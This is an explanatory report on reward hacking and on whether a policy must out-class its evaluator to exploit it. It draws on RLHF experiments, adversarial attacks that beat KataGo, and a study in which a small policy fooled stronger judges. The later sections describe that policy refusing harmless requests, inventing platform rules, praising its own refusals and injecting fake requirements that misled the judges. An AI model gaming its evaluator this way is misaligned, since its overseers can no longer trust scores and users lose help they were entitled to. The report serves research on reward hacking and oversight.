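# Whether a policy must out-class its reward model or judge to exploit it

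## What it means for a policy to out-class its judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on ratings of its own answers. In RLHF and related methods, one model produces answers, a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use these methods where no simple rule can check an answer, such as for faithful summaries or helpful advice. The scoring model makes mistakes, though, and training can push the first model towards answers that exploit them. Researchers disagree about whether the first model must be cleverer than the scoring model for this to happen, as many people intuitively expect, partly because they use "cleverer" to mean several different things.

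The *policy* is the model being trained. The *evaluator* is the model whose score the policy learns to raise, and it can be a reward model or a judge. A *reward model* is a network trained on preference comparisons (people liked answer A more than answer B) to output a number for any answer. A *judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers. Either one is *frozen* if nobody updates it while the policy trains.

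### How training against an evaluator works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic recipe into three stages: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences for a reward model, then optimize the language model by sampling answers and rating them. Reward hacking arises in the last stage. A developer who uses a judge instead of a reward model can skip the second stage.

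*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used a small version of the loop. At each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight grade-school maths problems, and a judge scored all 64. The judge saw the problem and the answer but no answer key. The optimizer then compared each score with the average for the same problem and made above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. Training then moved on to the next eight problems.

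In a simplified version, suppose the judge scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, and accepts three of the eight answers to a problem. The average score is 0.375, so training weights each accepted answer by +0.625 and each rejected answer by −0.375, before any rescaling. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the two right ones.

A *false positive* is a wrong or bad answer that the evaluator accepts, and it can look ordinary. In one of Wang's problems, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, accepted the answer.

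The *proxy reward* is the score used to train the policy. The *gold reward* is a separate standard that plays no part in training, which researchers use to check whether the policy has really improved. For maths problems, it can be an answer key. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on its preferences. This made measurement cheap, but "gold" there means agreement with another model rather than with people.

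*Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward by using the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. Some definitions are stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) requires that optimizing the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the true reward to fall below that of the policy before training. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 66% to 78% over 150 steps, while accuracy began and ended at 61%. The policy became more convincing but no more correct, which is reward hacking under the broad definition but not under the one in *Correlated Proxies*. The broad definition suits this report because the report is about the effects of evaluators' errors.

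*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. To say how far into training that stage begins, researchers often use *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from its starting point π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln [π(answer) / π₀(answer)], over answers drawn from π.

KL distance is measured in nats. At 3 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 20 times as probable as it was at the start (e³ ≈ 20). *Best-of-n* sampling involves no training; it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for its KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.2 nats for the best of 64. Gao and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so the measure is good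 for comparing runs of one method but poor for comparing methods. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits this penalty.

### What "stronger" can refer to

Parameter counts are the easiest comparison to report and probably the least informative. One of Wang's judges had 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy but solved nearly as many of the held-out problems (58.5%, against 61% for the policy). Training compute is also an indirect measure, because it measures what went into training a model rather than the ability that resulted.

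Skill at the task itself is closer to what people usually mean by out-classing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge supplies the reward.) When they had the judge solve the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The policy was larger than the judge from the start, but it initially scored slightly lower and passed the judge only after a little training.

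Judging answers is a different skill again. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, and measured separately how often each verifier accepted right answers (the true-positive rate) and rejected wrong ones (the true-negative rate). A policy that hacks its judge relies on the judge failing to reject wrong answers. Better solvers were generally better verifiers, but the relation was roughly linear only on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems it flattened out, and on hard ones it had a threshold. Other work finds that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models working on difficult mathematics classified the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. This advantage depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025)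 contrasts Sudoku, where checking a filled grid is quick, with matrix multiplication, where checking a result takes much the same work as computing it. A judge that solves worse than the policy can therefore still grade it well, at least on some tasks.

A judge's skill depends on the answers it is grading. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and without a counter-measure it fell steadily during training. The judge's weights were frozen, so the correlation fell because the policy had changed the mix of answers being graded.

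The last sense is strength against third parties, which matters mostly for games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes Go programs trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They succeed but lose to human amateurs. Which side is stronger therefore depends on whether one looks at their matches against each other or at their results against everyone else.

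### Average strength and worst-case weakness

The Go result is possible because a player's average strength is different from its worst-case weakness. Average strength is performance over the opponents or positions that normally turn up. Worst-case weakness, which game theorists call *exploitability*, is how much the opponent that does best against this particular player gains above the value that perfect play would guarantee that opponent. Nobody can compute exploitability for a game as large as Go, but any successful attack gives a lower bound on it.

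An evaluator also has an average and a worst case. Its published accuracy is an average over some collection of answers, typically ones that ordinary models wrote. Its worst case is the share of wrong answers it would accept from a policy that produced only the ones it handles worst. Training moves the policy from ordinary answers towards those, so a good average doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will be accurate on the answers the policy ends up producing. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two maths judges, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate before policy training, at 0.979 against 0.933, but it accepted a single opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge.

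### Three claims about what exploitation requires

The *gap account* holds that the capability gap, the difference in skill between evaluator and policy, sets how fast and how far the policy exploits the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues put it most plainly: reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave a related idea a mathematical form. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, with chess-style Elo ratings for each, so that the overseer's chance of winning is

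1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_overseer)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues rated skill in each role separately from general ability because, in their games, extra general ability sometimes improved skill in a role a lot and sometimes hardly at all. A gap between policy and judge could matter because a better solver makes subtler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues did find that verifiers missed more of the errors made by strong models than of those made by weak models.

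The *judge account* holds that the judge's error rate determines how fast and how far the policy exploits it, regardless of the policy's skill. Wang, who named both accounts, points out that distinguishing them requires a crossed design, in which policy-judge pairs have similar gaps but different judges. Making a judge worse both raises its error rate and widens the gap, so the results of an experiment that varies only the judge will usually fit both accounts.

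The third claim, the *sampling claim*, is that a policy needs only feedback from the evaluator and some chance of producing an answer that the evaluator misjudges in order to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues explain that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it.

| | Change only the judge | Change only the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap account | A weaker judge means faster and deeper exploitation | A stronger policy means faster and deeper exploitation |
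| Judge account | A judge with more false positives means faster and deeper exploitation | Little or no difference |
| Sampling claim | A difference only if the verdict changes on answers the policy actually produces | A difference only if the new policy produces misjudged answers more or less often, whichever side is the more skilled |

The claims differ in the right-hand column, so experiments that hold the judge fixed and change the policy deserve the most weight. Even these experiments do not separate the claims perfectly, because a judge's error rate depends on whose wrong answers it is grading. When Wang measured four judges before training, each accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy than from the 0.5-billion one (22% against 16% for the best judge). A defender of the gap account can fairly argue that the judge's error rate already reflects part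 of the policy's skill.

The sampling claim also differs from the other two in that it is about whether a policy *must* out-class its evaluator to exploit it. One clear case of a weaker policy exploiting a stronger evaluator would show that it need not. That case would not show whether a wider gap makes exploitation faster, which is the main subject of the gap account.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical training run, a policy writes 64 answers per step for 100 steps, or 6,400 in all. The judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which the policy produces on average once in every 1,000 samples. The expected number of appearances is 6.4, and the chance that it never appears is 0.999^6400, or about 0.2%, so the optimizer will almost certainly get the opportunity to reinforce it.

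If the policy instead produces the wrong answer once in a million samples, the expected number of appearances is 0.0064, and the chance of even one is about 0.6%. The run would need nearly 11,000 steps for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. The judge is as flawed as before, but this policy will almost certainly not exploit the flaw during the run. Neither calculation depends on which model is stronger.

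A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so in theory it can find any answer that its judge wrongly rewards. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that finite sampling limits which answers it can reach in practice. The same limit applies to right answers. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing on a task that the starting model never solved, but all four learned a version that it solved about 20% of the time. A reward has the same effect on training whether the answer was right or misjudged, so a policy should likewise fail to learn an exploit that it never samples.

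Six appearances give the policy an opportunity to learn the exploit, but they may well be too few to matter. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold only after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern. At 6.4 rewards per 100 steps, collecting 234 would take about 3,700 steps, or fewer if the early rewards made the answer more common. They also ran a policy with no such patterns planted in its fine-tuning data against a judge with known flaws. The policy produced 5 of the relevant answers in 76,800 samples, and no exploit developed.

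The policy's skill can still affect the production rate, which the example took as given. A more capable policy may write more solutions that look plausible but have subtle flaws a judge can miss, and fewer with wrong sums or stray braces. Whether this makes it more likely to exploit a given judge depends on which of these errors the judge accepts.

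## Go programs that lose to amateurs but beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, combines a neural network with a search. The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before it moves, KataGo usually searches possible continuations and uses the value head to judge the positions it reaches. The number of positions it searches per move is its number of *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like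 a weak professional with no search, is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, and is more than 600 Elo points above the top human at 512. These estimates combine results from matches between several programs, and assume that a program which beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. The attacks show that this assumption can fail, but ELF OpenGo's record is more direct evidence that KataGo is superhuman. ELF OpenGo, an older program that KataGo has overtaken, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

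### How the attackers learned

An *adversarial policy*, or attacker, is an agent that learns only to beat one fixed opponent, the *victim*. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots. Wang and colleagues combined that approach with KataGo's own training method.

The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but they could also feed any position to the victim's network and read its output. They could not see the network's weights, and the victim did not learn from the games. Anyone who can run a copy of an open-source Go program has this much access.

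KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary entirely in games against KataGo, and it learned only from its own turns, with the result of the game as the signal. A program that searches ahead has to predict its opponent's replies, and ordinary self-play programs predict them with their own network. The adversary's search drew these replies from the policy head of KataGo's network, so it planned against KataGo in particular. The predictions were imperfect because they treated KataGo as if it did no search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's whole search for each predicted reply, but it took too much compute to use when KataGo was playing with many visits.

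The attackers' networks started from random weights because copying KataGo's weights would have broken the access rules, and because Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage the attackers to look for weaknesses rather than become slightly better Go players. But a random player almost never beats a strong program, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, met this problem when they attacked their own replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In chess, their attacker learned to beat a version trained on 50,000 batches of data but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. They believe that it never found a first exploit against the later versions and so had nothing to reinforce, as the sampling claim would predict.

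Wang and colleagues worked around the problem with a curriculum. KataGo's developers had published its entire training history, so an attacker could start against an early, weak version and move to a later one after winning more than half its games. The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. It ran from a small early network to the strongest one available, then raised that network's visits step by step to 131,072. The attackers could also learn a little from games they lost, because KataGo's training method has the network predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point.

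### An attack that makes KataGo pass too early

The first attacker, the pass-adversary, took 20.4 Nvidia V100 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute that went into KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search.

The attacker won by securing one corner and leaving scattered stones in the large areas that KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and take them off the board before counting. Under the rules of these matches, which allow a computer to score the board automatically, the stones stay on the board and stop the surrounding area from counting as KataGo's. KataGo passed, the attacker passed in reply, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and the network predicted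 an average winning margin of about 135 points, when KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86.

One could object that KataGo lost only on a technicality, since it had won by any human standard. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any other set, and that they had configured it to play by them and switched off its optional features for human-style play. This is a fair reply, but the pass attack is still much less impressive than the other attack, because a little search defeats it. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. A version that fully simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games against 8 visits, but only 8% against 16. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their AlphaZero replica, which misjudged how the computer would score dead stones. In a later edition of that work, their attacker won 90%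 of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 visits.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. When they repeated the training procedure against the defended version, the new adversary learned a quite different strategy.

### The cyclic attack

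The second attacker, the cyclic-adversary, first builds a small cluster of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the cluster with stones that join into a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere. When the ring runs out of liberties, the attacker captures all of it and gains enough stones and territory to win the game.

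A Go expert on the team analyzed one of these games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and up to move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. A person who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network cannot detect when this information returns to a point already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this hypothesis. They changed the colour of one or two stones in positions with a ring, which broke the ring but left the best next moves and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

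The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these matches against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker's win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the 95% interval is roughly 58% to 84%, but even at the low end the attacker wins more than half the time.

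Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of this went to the victim's searches in the later stages of the curriculum. The attacker played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. A checkpoint from about halfway through, at 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the defended version with 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes renewed attacks that beat the patched versions too.

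### Is the attacker just a better player?

A more efficient training method might in principle produce a stronger Go player than KataGo with 14% of the compute. Wang and colleagues would not have counted that as an attack, so they looked for *non-transitivity*, a cycle of wins like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker had to beat KataGo, KataGo had to beat some third player, and that third player had to beat the attacker.

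The third player was Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, he beat the cyclic-adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass-adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team also put the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server for a month, which gives stronger evidence than four games by one author. It played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice rank.

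If skill at Go were a single number, these results would contradict each other. By the Elo formula in the previous section, a 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, and therefore far above any living human player.

In the games against humans, the attackers predicted their opponents' moves with KataGo's network, so their plans relied on bad predictions. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the results, but they did not test this. This flaw probably doesn't matter much for the present question, because a player that needs a copy of its opponent's network to play well isn't strong in the ordinary sense.

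Two other results also suggest exploitation. More search makes KataGo steadily stronger, but the cyclic-adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and searching more did not help and may have hurt slightly. The attackers were also poor at beating weaker versions of KataGo. As the pass-adversary trained, its win rate against an older, weaker KataGo network fell to around 22%, while it kept winning nearly every game against the newest one. Cyclic-adversaries that beat the newest network also did badly against a very early one. The team's expert, who studied games from the middle of training, suspects that the early network survived by accident, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group under attack.

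Experiments by Gleave and colleagues separate exploitation from skill more cleanly than anything in Go. In one of their games, a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a second humanoid tries to block it. Their attacker, a blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner, never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner's losses to a normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker had therefore won because the sight of its body disrupted the runner's network, not because it physically obstructed the runner. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

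### KataGo's value head as an evaluator

KataGo's value head scores Go positions much as a reward model scores answers, and on ordinary positions it is better than any human. In the games that the cyclic adversary won, the value head typically gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of victory for most of the game. That estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

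For the pass attack, Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's value head fails because the positions are so unlike those in its self-play. A lack of capacity can't be the reason. The attackers' networks have 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and need about a forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position. Yet the pass-adversary's network judged these positions almost perfectly because it had trained on them. Just before the end of its games, it estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, and it won 98.8% of them.

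The comparison with reward hacking is limited because the attacker's reward came from the actual result of the game, not from KataGo's value head. A misjudgement by KataGo helped the attacker only if KataGo then played badly enough to lose, whereas a policy trained against a reward model is rewarded as soon as the model misjudges an answer. Other things being equal, this should make exploitation easier for a language model than for a Go attacker. But the Go attackers had a reliable signal of whether a trick had worked, and they used it to improve.

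### How far more search protects the victim

KataGo searches only a limited number of moves ahead and relies on its value head to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can miss a capture that takes long enough to complete. With unlimited search, it would find every capture.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a realistic amount of extra search helps. They took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against an earlier cyclic adversary, each from the last moment when KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

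The attacker learned to set deeper traps when it trained against victims that searched more. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average. In 25 games by the fully trained attacker against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came about 8.4 moves before. KataGo was also given a billion visits on five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

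Search makes KataGo better both at playing and at judging rings, so the falling win rates in the table above fit the gap account and the judge account equally well. Training attackers of different general strength against the same KataGo might have distinguished the two accounts, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

### The same trick against other programs

The cyclic-adversary also occasionally beat other superhuman Go programs, which suggests that the attack does not depend on a quirk of KataGo's weights. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, and even the best humans almost never beat either program.

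People were much better at transferring the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on the public server at the time. In the game he lost, according to *Human games*, he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

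Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post that explains the trick to other players, puts him at about 6 dan, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. His wins show that once somebody has found the weakness, a player far weaker than KataGo can exploit it with no access to its network and no training compute, but they don't show that a novice could do the same.

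Finding the weakness was much harder. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their attack. Rings are rare in normal play. The team also tried several simple scripted attacks, such as playing along the edges or mirroring the opponent's moves, but none worked well against the defended KataGo, even when it played without search.

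### What the attackers had on their side

The attackers were poor Go players, but they had several advantages. The victim never changed, so a trick that worked once would keep working. They could query the victim's network for its likely move in any position, and they did so constantly, both in training and during games. They could also practise on a series of weaker victims of increasing strength. The cyclic-adversary had as much compute as 74 of these chips supply in a month.

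A language model trained against a frozen evaluator also has a fixed target, and it receives a score for every answer it produces. But it normally lacks the Go adversaries' other advantages, since it can't simulate the evaluator while composing an answer and isn't trained against a curriculum of weaker evaluators. It is hard to say how much each advantage contributed in Go, because Wang and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. The pass-adversary suggests that large amounts of compute are not always necessary. The attack that used a large amount had to beat a defended victim with deep search.

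### Which senses of "out-class" the case refutes

The Go results show that an exploiter doesn't have to be the better player overall. The cyclic-adversary plays at the level of a human novice, yet it beats KataGo, which is stronger than any human.

The Go results also show that an exploiter doesn't need more training compute than its target, or more search per move, since the attacker won with 600 visits against KataGo's 10 million. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't need a larger network, because the attacker's own network is far smaller than KataGo's but its search also uses KataGo's network. Pelrine's games are better evidence that an exploiter doesn't need a copy of the stronger network.

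The attacker still out-classes KataGo in two senses. It wins their matches, but that is true by definition, since exploiting KataGo here means beating it. The more interesting sense is skill at judging the particular positions that the attack produces. The pass-adversary's predictions were far more accurate than KataGo's on these positions, and Pelrine could see that a ring was in danger when KataGo's value head did not reflect it. A defender of the gap account could argue that this local gap is the one that matters. Even the local advantage was incomplete, however. In four of the ten lost games that the team's expert examined, the cyclic-adversary could have captured a ring but failed to. Sometimes it had mispredicted KataGo's reply, and the expert thinks it may also have misjudged some of the rings.

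## Small models that fool stronger judges

An exploit *transfers* when a policy learns it against one evaluator and it also works on another, as the Go attack on KataGo occasionally did against other programs. Through transfer, a weak policy can fool a strong judge it never trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter policy that trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge and learned answers that also fooled two much stronger models.

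### Small judges trained to copy a large one

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a large model as the gold standard. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights and about 120 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored answers to user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues filtered the results to about 164,000 examples, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as smaller judges to reproduce the scores.

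Some were *non-reasoning* judges, which output a score straight away. Others were *reasoning* judges, which write out their thinking first. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote nearly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer on average. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accurate scores by the formula

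1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

so a judge that was three points out earned 0.89 and one that was nine points out earned nothing. The main benefit of this second stage was fewer garbled outputs.

The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, where the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. They trained for up to 1,200 steps on requests that the judges had not seen. The gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 further requests.

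### Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed reward hacking

Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold reward rose and then fell, and every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against this judge with a KL penalty at four strengths, and none stopped the hacking.

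Because only the judge varied, the delay fits both the judge account and the gap account. The reasoning judges produced a more surprising result.

### An exploit that also worked on the gold judge

When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward. It climbed slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. Because the gold reward never fell, the usual test did not detect a problem, and they found it only when they read the answers.

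In one example, the Llama policy was asked to write at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter judge, it refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write any text. It then announced the end of the response and commented that the refusal was correct and well explained. Next, it invented a rule against essays, texts of 350 words and advice about personal habits, and praised the refusal again. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

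In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the user had asked for something forbidden, and found no adversarial content, so it gave the refusal a 9. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which text that a model is given to process affects it as if it were an instruction. A judge reads its instructions, the user's request and the answer as one stretch of text, so it can mistake a passage in the answer for background information about the task. A person who saw the request next to the refusal would be unlikely to make this mistake.

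Liu and colleagues had seen similar answers in preliminary runs, so the judge's prompt already included precautions against them. They had marked where the answer began and ended, and had instructed the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. They then revised the prompt to describe this pattern and added rules to the system message, which gpt-oss-120b was trained to prioritize over other text. After several attempts, the judge still failed to detect the exploit.

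The late jump is roughly what the sampling claim would predict for an exploit with several parts. The policy wrote at least 1,024 answers per step, or more than 700,000 by step 700, whereas Wang's maths policies wrote 9,600 in a whole run. Liu and colleagues also attribute the jump to sufficient exploration. They do not trace how the policy came to combine the refusal, the invented rule and the praise, so it is unclear whether it found the combination by chance or built it up piece by piece. Either way, a run of 600 steps would have missed the steep rise.

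### GPT-4.1 preferred the answers too

Liu and colleagues next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which was not used to train the policy or its training judge. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", which include software engineering and mathematics problems.

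| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, trained on a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, trained on a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The policy that refused to write essays scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than GPT-4.1 itself. It scored much lower on the hard prompts.

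The other Llama policy in the table trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers to the same request that it beat. The policy nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025, on both parts of the benchmark. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise, and extra requirements that the policy presented as part of the user's request and then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which biased it towards the answer that met them.

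For the hard prompts, the benchmark instructed GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the other two. This should help a judge that is good at the task, but it did not stop the exploit, perhaps because the text the policy added changed what GPT-4.1 took the task to be. GPT-4.1 could be much better than the policy at writing or programming and still fail to distinguish the user's words from the policy's, since the two skills seem fairly separate.

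### Why the exploit may have carried upward

Most of the judges Liu and colleagues trained did not lead to answers that fooled the gold judge. The table below compares six of them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge used to train the policies | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward late in training |
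|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with marking guides from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises steeply |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises steeply |

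Agreement on ordinary answers does not explain why only some exploits transferred. The two 4-billion-parameter judges started from the same model and differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to an exploit that transferred. The 14-billion-parameter judge with marking guides had the highest agreement, but policies trained on it fooled only that judge.

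A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also learns its mistakes. If gpt-oss-120b gives too much weight to claims about what a policy forbids, a small judge that imitates its reasoning may do the same, and a policy that finds this weakness in the small judge has also found it in the large one. A judge trained only on final scores has to find its own way of reaching them, so its errors are less likely to match the gold judge's. The results for the original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without further training, fit this explanation. It quickly gave its policies higher scores, but the gold judge's scores for them rose only slightly.

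Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion: supervising a judge's reasoning process makes it more effective than supervising only its verdicts. Both interpretations could be right, since imitation copies good reasoning along with bad. Liu and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to show the adversarial answers to the judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning.

Some of their other results suggest that the small judge has to imitate the gold judge fairly well. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold reward still fell late in training, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. They also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning, averaging about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained with these judges did not, on average, reach the same gold reward. This is weaker evidence,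 because the judges with shorter reasoning also agreed less with the gold judge.

Imitation cannot fully explain why the answers fooled GPT-4.1, because none of the small judges had copied its reasoning. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer and may share some weaknesses. Arena-Hard's other default judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. It therefore remains open whether the exploit would work on a judge from another company.

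### How much weaker the policy was

Liu and colleagues did not compare the original Llama-3.1-8B with its judges on a common test of skill, but the Arena-Hard results allow a rough comparison. A fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on hard prompts, far below GPT-4.1, and the 8-billion-parameter model was presumably weaker still. Training then made the policy less useful because it learned to refuse harmless requests. It was therefore worse at doing what users ask than the two large models it fooled.

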